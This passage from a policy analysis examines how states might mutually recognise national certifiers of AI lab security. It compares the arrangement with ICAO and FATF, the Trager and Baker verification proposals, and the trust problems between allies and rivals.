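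If B's lab is behind A's, B's experts would also be tempted to look for technological secrets, because a few days with A's files could be worth more to B than the whole recognition agreement. Trager and colleagues expect that states with less advanced AI industries may try to use international institutions to discover such secrets, as some apparently did at the IAEA. A and B could also start passing each other's certifiers regardless of merit, and C would have no way to notice.

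Among allies, the loss on the left side of the inequality includes much more than recognition. If B's assessors stole secrets from A, B would risk losing access to A's intelligence and military cooperation. The fourth premise therefore depends mostly on the states' other dealings, which the arrangement does little to change.

### What a failed certifier loses

Like a firewall maker that sells abroad, an AI lab with many foreign customers might care about recognition and press its government to improve a failing certifier.

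If C stops recognizing a Dutch certificate, it can keep the firewall out of its offices, but rejecting A's audits wouldn't give it similar protection. A's labs would go on training models behind the same defenses, and a thief who took the weights could still use them against C. C could refuse to buy from A's labs, but then it would have only one supplier left. C depends on A's labs more than they depend on C. After the American order in June, Anthropic suspended the two models for all its customers because it couldn't easily separate out the foreign customers.

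A formal vote wouldn't be much better. A would presumably support its own certifier, so a majority against the certifier would need both B and C. B's lab competes with A's, so A could dismiss B's vote as commercially motivated. C would then have the deciding vote, but it would have nobody qualified to advise it.

For the fifth premise to hold, states would have to make recognition a condition for getting something A values, such as advanced chips, sites for data centers or access to a large market. There are precedents for this in aviation and banking.

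### Aviation audits and money-laundering evaluations

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits whether a state can oversee the safety of its airlines. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing and has experts from other countries evaluate how well a state applies them. Like the arrangement, both assess the overseer more than the companies it oversees.

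| | The arrangement | ICAO | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A national certifier | A state's oversight of aviation | A state's laws and how they work in practice |
| Main question | Does the certifier still meet the requirements? | Can the state make its airlines follow international standards? | Does the state have the rules, and does it achieve 11 defined outcomes? |
| After a poor result | Six months for corrections, then possible loss of recognition | Help from ICAO and other states, and possible restrictions by individual countries | A place on a public "grey" or "black" list |

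The restrictions in aviation come from states. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does its own assessments of whether other countries can meet the international standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't add flights to the United States. FATF's lists work similarly, because banks treat business with a listed country as riskier.

Trager and colleagues give an example of an audit that led to improvement. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated courses. ICAO later reported that the country had resolved a significant safety concern. This is one case, reported by the organization that arranged the help. Trager and colleagues also cite a broader study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that agreements with enforcement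 provisions tied to trade and finance law were the most likely to achieve their aims. That supports sanctions in general, though states willing to accept such provisions may have been more willing to comply anyway.

Lab assessments could examine outcomes, as FATF's do. Foreign experts could ask A's certifier how many serious faults its auditors found last year, how long the labs took to fix them, and whether this year's attempted break-in got further than the last one. The number of known thefts would be a poor measure, because a lab may never notice a skilled thief.

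The sanctions would be harder to copy. FAA assessments matter because airlines all over the world want to fly to the United States. In AI, the country with the large market also has most of the leading labs. If A is that country, B and C have little market access to deny it.

### Certifying states instead of labs

Trager and colleagues modeled their 2023 proposal on these bodies and on the International Maritime Organization. Under it, a new International AI Organization would certify states, not labs or individual AI projects. Each state would regulate its own companies, and the organization would check that the state had written the international standards into law and could enforce them.

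Under the proposal, a state might have to require three kinds of license. The first would cover models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ operations. The second would cover the companies that train them, which would have to show that their systems are secure. The third would cover data centers with more than about 1,000 specialized chips, whose operators would need strong defenses against model theft. A certified state would therefore have something close to a mandatory lab security audit.

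The proposal has much stronger sanctions than the arrangement. States would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. If the organization made these bans a condition of certification, enforcement would be the default, and states would have to act together to avoid it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* later proposed a similar rule barring states without a certified regime for frontier AI from importing advanced chips.

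C would do better under this system. If it wanted to host a large data center, it could ask the international organization to monitor the operator on its behalf instead of building a regulator from nothing.

However, the proposal keeps international inspectors out of the most advanced labs, because Trager and colleagues think that secrets would probably leak if an international body scrutinized those labs. The organization would have to judge A's regulator largely from A's laws and from whatever the regulator chose to show it. This raises the third premise again, because the organization would have less access than a Common Criteria team has. Trager and colleagues expect that some states will also want to run their own checks, as the United States does in aviation.

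The import ban would also be expensive for C to use. So much software, design and office work now involves AI that a ban on A's AI could affect a large share of what C buys abroad, and A might reasonably doubt that C would impose it. The proposal includes a warning that the stricter version could collapse if a few key markets left.

### Among allies

If A and B are allies, they would probably do best to start with something narrow, as France and Germany did with a simpler kind of product certificate. ANSSI's *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement* covers only certificates from fixed-time evaluations. The participants plan to build trust in each other's technical judgment through open discussion, which the agreement describes in much the same words as the Common Criteria preamble. Two certifiers who talk often can agree on what a finding means more easily than 18 can.

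The United States and Britain took a first step in AI in 2024, when the US Department of Commerce announced that their AI safety institutes would develop a common approach to testing, look into exchanging staff, and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Using a public model avoids most of the secrecy problem, so the test can't show whether the institutes would share the file on a lab's security.

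After a few years of such contact, A and B could probably agree on measured requirements and know whether each other's certifiers were competent. Neither would have much reason to spy. They would still have to overcome their reluctance to show foreigners the files, and the American order of June 2026 suggests that allies can't count on an exception.

C would gain less from peer assessment than B would. If B's experts found A's certifier lax, they might raise it privately and give A time to correct it. C would then see only that both certifiers always pass their assessments.

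### Between rivals

When A and B are rivals, B can't assume that A's records are accurate. Peer assessors can catch a careless certifier because carelessness tends to leave gaps in a file. But a government that intends to deceive them can produce a complete and convincing file on a lab that nobody audited properly, and experts who never visit the lab are unlikely to find out. The arrangement's members designed their method to detect incompetence among partners, and it offers almost no protection against fraud.

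Sharing the files could also help a rival directly. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train a model to help with them. A file on a lab's physical and network security would carry less of this risk, but it would give a hostile intelligence service a good starting point for breaking in.

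Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that an agreement between American and Chinese leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless both sides have agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize follow-up.

Rivals have nevertheless worked together on verification. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping progress on arms control. The scientists were testing measurement methods, so neither side had to trust the other's paperwork. A and B could similarly test a way to measure outgoing data in an empty data center.

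More recent work on verifying AI agreements assumes from the start that a state may be hiding something. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification:

| Layer | What it would provide |
|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of what the chips ran |
| Taps on the network between chips | A comparison of the traffic with the declared use |
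| Sensors, such as power meters | A check that the declared computing adds up to the expected total |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports of violations from staff |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts |
| National intelligence | Evidence that the other state didn't choose to provide |

A state would declare how it uses large numbers of AI chips. The layers would then test whether the declaration was true and whether the state had any undeclared data centers. The first three layers are not ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly warns that existing chips may not withstand a determined state if their sealed areas are used to let one state test another's model without seeing it.

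These layers would verify compliance with rules about what states train and run. They would contribute less to a security audit, since a power meter doesn't show whether an employee could steal the weights. The last three layers would be more useful, because an engineer who knows that an audit file is false could tell an interviewer or a whistleblower program. How well this works depends on how many people know about the deception and how loyal they are.

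Governments could prepare for such verification before they agree on any rules. In 2026, IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China for this preparation, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together.

### Changes to the model

Shortening the interval between visits would be the easiest change. If two experts visited each of the two certifiers for five days every year, the visits would take 20 expert-days a year instead of four. That would cost little compared with lab audits at $1 million or more each, but foreigners would read the labs' files five times as often. A and B could instead exchange a yearly summary of changes in staff, workload and rules, and review files every two years or after a serious incident.

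Joint audits would improve the evidence more. If an expert from B worked alongside A's auditors, B would no longer depend entirely on what A's certifier wrote down. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) goes further, proposing that a network of AI safety institutes oversee audits of models, information security and governance. The states could limit what the visiting expert learns by choosing which parts of the audit the expert attends. For example, the expert could watch a trial transfer of data and an attempt to run unsigned software, but not sit in when the auditors discuss the design of the computer network.

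Publishing the verdicts, as the EUCC already requires for its high-level certifiers, would help the labs' customers. But with so few labs, thieves could infer from a bad verdict on B's certifier that B's only lab may be poorly defended, so B would fight any criticism. The states could publish the date and the assessors' countries immediately and withhold the verdict until the six months for corrections are over.

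Assessors from consuming states would have the best incentives, since C has no lab to favor or to use A's secrets, but they would lack the experience. C could lend staff to A's or B's certifier for two years, if either would take them, or the states could relax the rule and accept people who have protected banks or nuclear sites. However, C might not stay neutral, because a state that hopes to have a lab in a few years could use what its assessors read. According to RUSI, the cutoff in June has added to the pressure on other countries to develop their own AI, and a group of British companies has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

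Direct inspection of a lab would be the largest departure from the arrangement, because states would no longer be relying on an audit without inspecting the lab themselves. Allies could inspect only after a theft, when a whistleblower contradicts the file, or before a government relies on a certificate at SL4 or above. The inspectors would come for a few days to answer a specific question. Rivals would want an inspection almost every time, and A would fear that the inspectors had come to learn how to steal the weights.

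Inspections also raise the issue of consent. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, others may presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules. The arrangement's rule of consent includes no such presumption. For lab inspections, A would have to agree in advance that a refusal ends recognition at once. Otherwise, it could refuse the inspections that the others most needed.
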